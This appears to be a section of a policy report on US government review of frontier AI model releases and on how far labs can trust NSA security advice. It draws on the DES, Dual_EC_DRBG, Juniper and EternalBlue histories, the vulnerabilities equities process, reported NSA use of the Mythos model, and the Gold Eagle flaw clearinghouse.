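To a lab planning its next launch, these events can look like a licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to one, though no single step created it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The two would probably disagree about whether the government should license AI, so their agreement that it has begun to do so carries some weight.

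Officials' statements suggest that companies can't freely refuse the voluntary review. Lutnick said that his department had approved Fable. His conditions also covered the release of future models, and he threatened new controls if Anthropic broke them. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, though a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came up later. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which suggests that refusing could damage a company's relationship with the government.

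The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen to a lab that refused. No lab is publicly known to have released a model over the government's objection since June, so outsiders can't be sure. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the licensing interpretation fits the events better. Each has had a model held back, and each restored or widened access only after the government agreed. For a start-up or a company that publishes its weights, the scheme still looks voluntary, or seems not to apply at all.

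Even for the large labs, it isn't clear that any decision has depended on the NSA's benchmark. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic, and no agency has publicly tied the GPT-5.6 decision to a test score. The order centres on a technical judgement by the NSA's director, but that judgement may so far have mattered less than a cabinet secretary's discretion.

A licensing law would normally give a company published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. The present arrangement seems to offer a lab only the deadline, a 30-day limit that comes from a voluntary scheme. A lab can therefore object to this arrangement and still support licensing. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

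### Models that nobody has named

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally delays them. He compared this to a "secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models, give dates or identify his sources for this claim. He broadly approves of what the government and the labs have done, so he had no apparent wish to make the NSA look heavy-handed.

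The sentence may reveal less than it seems to. "Pulled back" would describe what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and arguably to GPT-5.6. Those three might be most of the "several". "Rejected" is harder to match with any public event. It could mean that officials forbade a release, sent a model back for better safeguards, or turned down a lab's proposed list of partners.

If the government has rejected models that the public has never heard of, it is much harder to argue that the testing is voluntary, though not impossible. A cooperative scheme that worked well would also produce cases in which the NSA found something dangerous and the lab chose not to release the model. The labs involved would know whether the government rejected the model or the lab chose to withhold it, but they may have signed nondisclosure terms, which the order allows, and they want the government to clear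 their future models.

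## Security advice from agencies that also break codes

Much of the help agencies offer labs is advice, such as which equipment to buy, how to encrypt the weights, or how much data to let out of the building. An agency that also breaks codes can benefit from giving bad advice, because a flaw only it knows about in a widely used product lets it read other people's messages. The NSA has advised the public on encryption since the 1970s. It helped strengthen a cipher, and it almost certainly sabotaged a random-number generator.

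### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) began looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. IBM had already built a cipher for cash machines, and a revised version became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau wanted a cipher that was safe even if an attacker knew everything about it except the key. The government therefore published the full design, but not the reasons for it.

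DES scrambles eight bytes of text at a time, in 16 rounds, and mixes part of the key into each round. It uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. Simple algebra can undo everything else in DES, so bad tables would make the whole cipher insecure. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, who was on IBM's team, finally explained how the team had chosen the tables.

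The team was defending against an attack now known as differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then tracks that difference through the rounds. The key changes both messages identically, so it doesn't affect the difference, much as adding the same secret number to 12 and 15 leaves them three apart. Only the tables disturb the difference. If a table often turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can guess what happens in each round and eventually work out the key.

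IBM's rules made those guesses unreliable. For any input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and at most eight can produce the same output difference, so a guess about one table is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules made differences spread, so that they affect at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attacker who has to guess correctly through 12 rounds meets about 19 tables and will succeed, very roughly, at most once in 4¹⁹ (275 billion) attempts. In practice the attack is harder still. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the method around 1990, estimated that they would need the victim's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of their choosing.

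IBM knew about the attack by 1974 but kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because the attack worked against many ciphers and publishing the design rules would have revealed it. Outsiders saw only unexplained tables, called S-boxes, that a spy agency had helped to shape, and many suspected a trapdoor. It is still unclear how much the NSA did. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the agency "indirectly assisted" with the tables and IBM made all the decisions. But Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes the NSA's Dickie George telling a conference that year, "We had to change the S-boxes."

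Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules from the tables alone. The secrecy did hurt people who designed other ciphers. From 1988, researchers broke versions of FEAL, a cipher developed by the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing pairs of messages in this way.

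The NSA's influence on the key was less benign. IBM had planned a 64-bit key, the agency wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing eight makes a search 256 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The other times in this table are scaled from that result.

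| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 13 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 56 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 20 months |

At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought that such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and need between six months and ten years to try every key, according to the Senate committee. Hardly anyone except a few governments could have afforded that. Some NSA staff had not wanted to help with a public cipher, and once the agency decided to help, they argued about how to limit the damage to its own eavesdropping. The result fits that aim well, because good tables closed a shortcut that any clever mathematician might one day have found, but the key was short enough for organisations with a great deal of money to try every possibility.

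George argued that American banks and government offices were going to depend on DES, so it had to be good. The NSA did recommend it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. But DES was only for unclassified data, so the agency never had to trust its most sensitive secrets to a 56-bit key. The key length was public, though, so critics were able to object to it before the government adopted the standard, and cautious users later encrypted everything three times, with more than one key.

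### A random-number generator with a hidden key

George also had a part in the NSA's most notorious public advice, which was about random numbers. Encryption needs them because a key that an attacker can predict is useless. A computer's random number generator gathers a little real randomness from unpredictable physical events and uses a formula to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. Some become secret keys, while others, called nonces, are sent openly across the network to mark each connection as new. With a good generator, an attacker can't work out the secret numbers from the public ones.

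In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and used two fixed constants, P and Q, that the NSA had supplied. P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible if the number is large.

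The generator keeps a secret number, s. Each time it runs, it calculates two points, sQ and sP. It gives out most of sQ as its random output and uses sP to make the next secret number. This is safe as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose that the person who chose them made P equal to 5Q. That person can take the output, sQ, and multiply it by five:

5 × sQ = s × 5Q = sP

They now have the next secret number without learning s, and can predict all of the generator's later output. The real multiplier would have about 77 digits, so nobody could find it by trial and error. The generator also drops 16 bits from each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

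John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors at NIST, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, a colleague on a parallel standard, replied that it was in essence a public key for "some random private key", the secret multiplier an attacker would want. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) found no legitimate reason for that ban. NIST eventually let users choose their own points but denied government security certification to any product that used them, so companies that wanted to sell to the government had to keep the NSA's points.

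Kelsey's notes on a draft show why NIST was a weak check. He wrote that the mathematics was at the limit of his competence and asked others, including "one of the NSA guys", to look it over. After the scandal broke, NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard and that the law requires it to consult the NSA, Scientific American reported. Both statements can be true, but an agency that lacks the expertise to judge the advice it receives can still weaken a standard without meaning to. CAISI, which is part of NIST, could have the same difficulty when it works with the intelligence agencies to develop tests of AI models.

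Outside researchers did better. Academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed in spring 2006, before NIST published the standard, that the generator's output was not quite random. At a cryptography conference in August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, explained the trick with P and Q in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*. In tests with their own Q, whose multiplier they knew, 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the generator's internal state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, because they couldn't tell whether the designer had kept the multiplier. *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) brought the warning to a wider public. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

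In September 2013 news organisations published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. ProPublica's *Revealed* described an NSA project, code-named Bullrun, that included efforts to weaken encryption standards. Ball, Borger and Greenwald (2013) reported that the United States was spending $250 million a year on a programme that worked covertly with technology companies to insert weaknesses into their products. The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in the random-number generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in an RSA product. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products.

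NIST advised against using the generator as soon as the documents appeared. NIST (2014) then dropped it from a draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and the final 2015 version also omitted it.

No outsider has proved that the NSA kept the multiplier, but its conduct is hard to explain otherwise. George said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. That doesn't explain why the agency would pay RSA to give it to customers. Bernstein and Lange, with other researchers, have shown how useful the multiplier would be. They put their own constants into widely used software and tried to break its encrypted web connections. Breaking a connection from one version of RSA's product took less than three seconds on a small group of computers, and the slowest attack on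 otherwise unmodified software took about three hours.

### How an intruder used Juniper's generator

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual_EC_DRBG seemed to be a good example because exploiting it required knowing the multiplier, but an intruder who can't discover the multiplier may be able to replace the constant with their own.

Juniper Networks makes equipment for virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that companies use to link distant offices. In 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to the software of some devices, with its own Q. It later said that it fed the output into a second generator, which should have made the trick impossible. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) analyzed the software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* and found that a programming error made it skip the second generator by default. The trick needs about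 26 bytes to be practical, and the same release lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, and the company has never explained why.

In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and swapped Q for another point. Whoever knew the multiplier for the new point could read traffic passing through the devices. The output still looked random, so no test of it could have revealed the swap. Juniper didn't announce that it had found the change until December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues do not say who was responsible. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation had linked the intrusion to a hacking group that works for the Chinese government.

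The intruder needed to change little more than a constant and the value that the software used to test itself, whereas putting a back door in a sound product normally takes many changes, any of which an engineer might notice. A laboratory had certified the software for government use without noticing that the second generator never ran. American government agencies used the devices, so a weakness that the NSA had promoted exposed its own government.

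### Google asks for help

Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The Washington Post reported the next month that the company was arranging for the NSA to help it analyse the attack and improve its defences. There is no evidence that the NSA gave Google bad advice, but neither side has published what the agency recommended, and a lawsuit seeking records of their contact failed.

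In October 2013 the Post published documents from Snowden showing that the NSA and GCHQ, in a joint programme named MUSCULAR, were copying data from the private cables that connected Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. Google encrypted the connections between its users and its network, but much of the traffic between its data centres travelled unencrypted. An NSA sketch marked the place where the encryption was removed and included a smiley face. According to one document, the programme had sent 181 million new records to the NSA's headquarters in the previous 30 days.

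The NSA said it pursued only valid foreign intelligence targets. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged at how far the government seemed to have gone to intercept data from its private network. The Post pointed out that the NSA already had a court-approved way to obtain users' data from Google. Google had started to encrypt the links before the Post's story, and in March 2014 it announced that it was encrypting every Gmail message moving between its data centres.

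It is not publicly known whether the tapping had begun by early 2010, or whether the people who advised Google ever heard of it. They may well not have been told. For Google, that would have been only slightly better than having advisers who knew and said nothing, because the people with the most relevant knowledge would have had no part in the advice. Even if every recommendation was sound, Google would still not have learned that someone was tapping its cables.

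### When the advice can be trusted

The best protection against bad advice is to let outsiders check it, but checking takes time and helps only if someone acts on what they find. Researchers outside the government did not rediscover the attack that the DES tables were built to resist until about 1990. They found the problem with P and Q within 14 months of the Dual EC standard's publication, but NIST took another six years to advise against the generator and nearly eight to remove it from the standard.

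Advice is also more believable when the adviser relies on the same system. An agency is unlikely to recommend a cipher to its own country's central bank if any competent hacker can break it. But its reliance on a system is much less reassuring when exploiting the weakness requires a secret key, because the agency expects to be the only one who has it. George could therefore sincerely plan to use Dual_EC_DRBG himself even if it had such a weakness. The Juniper intrusion shows that such an agency can be wrong about its own risk, which is another reason not to rely on its judgement.

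A lab should also consider whether anyone would notice a deliberate weakness. Everybody could see that the DES key was short, but a constant chosen to create a weakness looks like any other. Designers can solve this by calculating their constants from something public, such as the digits of pi, using a published method that anyone can repeat. If they don't, suspicion can last for years. After the scandal, Ronald Rivest, who co-invented the RSA cipher, served on a committee that reviewed NIST's standards. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* recounts that he recommended changing a second standard because the NSA had chosen its elliptic curves without explaining how. Nobody has publicly found a weakness in those curves.

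None of these tests would have helped Google, because they only apply to advice that someone has given. To find out what an adviser has left out, a company needs a second adviser who doesn't work for the first.

### Advice on protecting model weights

Most advice on protecting model weights passes these tests easily. Experts outside government also recommend keeping the weights on an isolated network, limiting how fast data can leave it and requiring two people in the room, and their reasons are public. A lab can also check the results, for example by measuring the speed of a connection it has limited to one megabit per second. It can therefore follow this sort of advice, including the NSA's published guides, without trusting the NSA.

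Labs should take more care with the numbers an agency recommends, because a limit can be strict enough to stop a criminal gang and still suit an agency with more money or patience. The lab should do its own calculations and go further than the agency suggests where this would slow its work only a little. Cutting a one-megabit-per-second connection to a quarter of its speed would stretch the theft of two terabytes of weights from six months to about two years, but it would also hold up legitimate work. Longer encryption keys cause much less delay. A modern cipher runs only a little slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key, but an attacker has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to search.

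Labs should be most suspicious of specific products for generating or storing keys, because anyone who can predict the random numbers behind a key can decrypt the weights it protects. One defence is to run two generators from unrelated suppliers and combine their outputs bit by bit. If the two are independent, the combined numbers are unpredictable as long as either generator is sound. Juniper's second generator should have given it similar protection but was not running, so a lab using this defence should also confirm that both generators are running.

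Some of the agencies' advice will come without reasons, because the reasons are classified. Whether a lab can safely follow it depends mainly on what the agency recommends. If the NSA recommends thicker shielding around a server room and won't say why, the lab might waste some money by complying. But the lab should refuse to adopt a shorter key, rely on a single approved product or remove a safeguard until someone can explain the reason in public.

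Google's experience is especially relevant to labs that train one model across several data centres, because the weights or changes to them have to travel between the buildings. A lab should encrypt those links whether or not an agency mentions them. It should also have private testers examine the parts of its network that the agency's advice doesn't cover.

A lab has better reason to trust the NSA's advice on guarding its model weights than its advice, or its silence, on guarding its customers' conversations. The agency wants to keep American models away from China and can get access to them by agreement, so it has little to gain from leaving the weights exposed. That might change if a lab fell out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The agency has more to gain from access to customers' conversations. Foreign officials and engineers presumably use these models, and the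 NSA, which tapped Google's cables for foreigners' data, would probably like to read their questions too.

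## Deciding whether to repair a flaw or exploit it

Intelligence agencies rarely need to plant a way into other people's computers, because ordinary software is full of accidental flaws. When the NSA finds a new flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will repair it for everyone, or stay quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. American agencies make this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process, which they designed before AI models could find flaws by the thousand. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake.

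### Who decides in Washington

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is the public charter for this process. Under it, the government should tell a product's maker about a flaw unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to respond.

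If the agencies can't agree, the Equities Review Board discusses the flaw at its monthly meeting and can decide by majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

The board's ten members are the White House budget office, the DNI's office, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice, so agencies that exploit flaws are well represented. But Treasury, Commerce and Energy have reason to argue for protecting banks, software companies and power grids.

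The members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a repair. They weigh these against the flaw's value for spying or police work and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter doesn't specify how much each factor should count. A flaw might seem minor because only a few AI data centres use the affected equipment, even if it exposed the weights of the most capable models.

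Some flaws don't get a full review. An agreement with an ally or a private company can restrict what the government discloses. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to get into a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. Flaws in NSA-approved encryption go to the NSA first, presumably including any that government staff find using AI. The charter is also a policy, not a law, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

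The government publishes few figures on these decisions. In fiscal year 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten came from earlier years, so the government had probably kept some of those ten before it changed its mind. The DNI's office did not know how many of the 39 had since been repaired. Congress's intelligence committees also receive counts of the flaws that agencies submitted and the flaws they excluded from review, but those counts are classified, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The public therefore can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction.

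The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, had estimated from interviews, public documents and budgets that the agency held only dozens of undisclosed flaws. Even if he was right, the number is a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw in Windows can expose hundreds of millions of computers.

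### The British version

GCHQ's own process, which it outlined publicly in 2018, also starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first. If they don't agree to disclose it, the case goes to a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. Officials review each undisclosed flaw at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process.

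A defender therefore normally chairs the British board, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the chair and the people who want to exploit the flaw ultimately have the same boss. Other departments can attend, but they are guaranteed less of a say than their American counterparts. GCHQ also excludes from review any flaw that an ally has already considered and then shared. If the NSA decides to keep a flaw and passes it to GCHQ, British officials may never consider whether repairing it would make British hospitals safer.

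### EternalBlue

British hospitals suffered from a flaw that the NSA had kept secret, in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Windows miscalculated the length of one part of an incoming message and copied more data into memory than it had made room for. An attacker who sent the right message could run a program on another computer without a password and without anyone there clicking on anything.

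The NSA exploited this with a tool called EternalBlue. The agency used it for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to The Washington Post in 2017. Early versions crashed so many target computers that staff nicknamed it EternalBluescreen. Officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to hide from Microsoft, but they kept the tool because it was producing a great deal of intelligence.

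In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA hacking tools for sale. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they got the tools. Once the NSA understood what it had lost, it warned Microsoft, which released a repair on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, the stolen tool that exploited the flaw Microsoft had repaired.

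On 12 May hackers released WannaCry, a program that spread between computers using EternalBlue, locked their files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. It might have done far more damage if a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not registered a web domain that happened to work as its off switch. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

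A second attack, NotPetya, began in Ukraine in June and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at about $10 billion. EternalBlue was responsible for only part of that damage, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords. Just over a year after the Shadow Brokers' first auction, the Century Foundation, a think tank, wrote that little had changed and that the NSA was still developing and buying zero-days. The White House published the charter that November, amid growing concern about such losses, according to The Washington Times (2017).

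WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the repair and did not, and the NSA's defenders can fairly criticize them for that. But the victims would have had years if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it, instead of waiting until the flaw was about to become useless to the agency anyway.

An agency can also lose such a secret by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after watching an NSA attack.

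### When keeping a flaw pays

A simple model captures most of this choice. Let V be the value of the intelligence that a flaw brings in over a year, D the damage that others would do if they found it, and p the chance that they find it in that year. Keeping the flaw pays only if

V > p × D

Suppose V is 10 and D is 100, in the same units. The two sides are equal when p is 10 percent, so the agency should keep the flaw if the chance is lower and report it if the chance is higher.

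Two studies from 2017 estimated that chance, one below 10 percent and the other above. RAND used data on more than 200 zero-days collected by a private group. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile in a year, and that an average flaw lasts almost seven years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent are found again within a year. In the example, the expected damage would be 5.7 by RAND's estimate, which favours keeping the flaw, but 15 to 20 by the other, which favours repair.

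The studies measured different things. RAND could count only flaws that became public, so it missed any that a foreign agency found and kept secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products that many people were already searching, so their rate may be too high for obscure software. Neither estimate includes the risk of theft. A 5 percent annual chance of theft would raise RAND's 5.7 percent to a combined 10.4 percent, just enough to change the decision on whether to repair the flaw or exploit it.

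Disclosure doesn't prevent all of the damage either, as WannaCry showed. If a repair would have prevented only 60 of the 100 units of damage, because many users would never install it, the break-even chance rises to almost 17 percent. An honest calculation has to include facts like this, which strengthen the agency's case for keeping the flaw secret.

The largest problem is that the people deciding whether to repair a flaw can see its intelligence value much more clearly than the damage it could cause. An NSA official can count the intelligence reports that came from exploiting it. Harm such as cancelled medical appointments is hypothetical until an attack happens, and then it falls on another organisation.

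### What AI does to the odds

Both studies describe a time when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. By early June 2026, organisations using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic has reported that Mythos detected 23,000 potential flaws in about 1,000 open-source projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Some of the 23,000 will be harmless or false alarms, but even a tenth of them would be about 60 times the number the American government disclosed in 2023.

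Suppose six foreign agencies and criminal groups are independently searching the same software, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9 percent, which is close to RAND's estimate. Better tools would raise that chance quickly.

| Each searcher's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected damage if D is 100 |
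|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 11.4 |
| 5% | 26.5% | 26.5 |
| 10% | 46.9% | 46.9 |

If V is 10, the agency should report the flaw once each searcher's chance of finding it has doubled. The true figures are unknown, but a model that can read a large program in an afternoon has presumably more than doubled that chance.

In practice, however, searchers are not independent. Two groups with similar models may well find and miss the same flaws. A flaw that the NSA finds with an AI model is therefore particularly risky to leave unrepaired, since anyone with a comparable model can probably find it too. A flaw that a human expert found only after two years of trying unusual ideas may stay secret for much longer.

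AI also helps software makers find flaws. If Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw before any attacker does, the NSA loses its access but nobody is harmed. A high rate of rediscovery is therefore less alarming when defenders make most of the discoveries. It still weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because a flaw that will probably last three months is less useful to a spy than one that might last seven years.

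The equities board would struggle with these numbers too. If the NSA used a model to find 1,000 new flaws in a year and other agencies disputed a quarter of its recommendations, the board would have about 21 disputed cases at each monthly meeting. Officials would have to set a default for some category of flaws instead of discussing each one, and the public might not learn whether the default was to disclose them or keep them secret.

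### The agencies' case for keeping some

Rob Joyce, who ran the process from the White House when the charter came out, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). If a foreign spy agency encrypts its messages well, there may be no other way to read them. Labs benefit directly, because a warning that a foreign service plans to steal a model's weights might come from a computer that the NSA entered through a flaw it had kept.

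Exploiting an accidental flaw is also less harmful than creating one. If agencies had to report every flaw they found, they would have more reason to press companies for deliberate back doors or to sabotage standards, as the NSA almost certainly did with Dual_EC_DRBG. Other countries would be unlikely to follow if the United States adopted such a rule. China has required companies since 2021 to report new flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that the ministry's system shares them with an arm of China's main civilian intelligence service.

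The agencies' best technical argument for exploiting a flaw is that repairing it may hardly matter. The security expert Dan Geer asked in 2014 whether flaws are sparse or dense. If a program has only three, repairing one makes it much safer, but if it has thousands, an attacker who loses one will find another. Mythos's results average about 23 potential flaws per project, which seems to support the agencies' argument.

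But this argument depends on searchers finding only a few of the flaws. If a model can find most of the 23, the maker can repair most of them, and the one an agency has kept secret may be among the last ways in. Easier searching therefore makes secrecy more harmful in well-maintained software, though reporting one more flaw in an old program that nobody repairs might achieve very little.

An agency has a reasonable case for exploiting a flaw instead of having it repaired when the flaw is hard to find and few people outside the target country use the product. The case is much weaker for a flaw in Windows or in the operating system on a lab's servers.

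### Mythos at the NSA

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that the NSA had been using Mythos for attack as well as defence. According to a summary of the report in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations, and people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model. WinBuzzer noted that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed any of this. The many other articles about it rely on the same Financial Times report.

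The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Those tests could lead to another EternalBlue. A new flaw in a Microsoft product is useful for both protecting American networks and attacking foreign ones, and the charter requires the NSA to submit it. Nobody outside the government knows how many such flaws the NSA has found or what happened to them.

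The reported reason for the offensive work is that America's adversaries will use similar tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. They probably will, which is a reason for the NSA to learn what such models can do, but also to repair the flaws the models find, since adversaries will find them too. The arrangement also puts Anthropic at greater risk, because a foreign government that regards it as a supplier of American cyberweapons has one more reason to break into it.

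### What Senator Warner said

The best-known claim about Mythos and secret networks comes from Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks, and he attributed the claim to General Rudd, the NSA's director. Rudd was not there to confirm it. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official page for the hearing, lists four witnesses, from an industry association and three research organisations. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, so a dramatic example helped his case.

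Later accounts were more modest. According to SecurityWeek, an American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that Mythos had found some flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, wrote that taking it literally would be a mistake, because the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* quotes his correction and explains that the test was authorised, although social media posts described a real breach.

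The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific and fits how such tests usually work. It is still worrying, since classified networks run a good deal of commercial software and some of the flaws may also exist in ordinary offices and at the labs. The NSA could protect its own computers by changing their settings, without ever telling the software's maker about the flaw. Neither Warner nor the official said whether anyone told the makers.

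More than 100 security experts and executives protesting against the June export controls on Anthropic's models wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had an interest in making the model sound less dangerous, but many said they regularly used other models for the same work. If they are right, the NSA can't expect to be the only one to find the flaws Mythos finds.

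### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for these flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports from companies and agencies, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and helps get the worst ones repaired. Taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

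Security experts doubt that Gold Eagle can do much. Most people who find a flaw will still tell the maker first, and the Carnegie Mellon University team that handles Gold Eagle's reports has too few analysts, so a report could wait weeks or months, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The experts were more positive about using the government's knowledge of foreign hackers to decide which repairs are urgent. That knowledge comes partly from the NSA, which is a good reason to involve the agency.

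A collection of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to an attacker. Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". At the clearinghouse's launch, officials said they were still building a system to distribute the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

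The NSA might not need to break in to read reports of flaws. The Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the reporting platform is a research centre sponsored by the Department of War, which includes the NSA. Such centres owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out. The law firm also found no published guidance, as of late July, on confidentiality or on how the government would share the data, so it is unclear whether the NSA's hackers may read a report before the maker has repaired the flaw.

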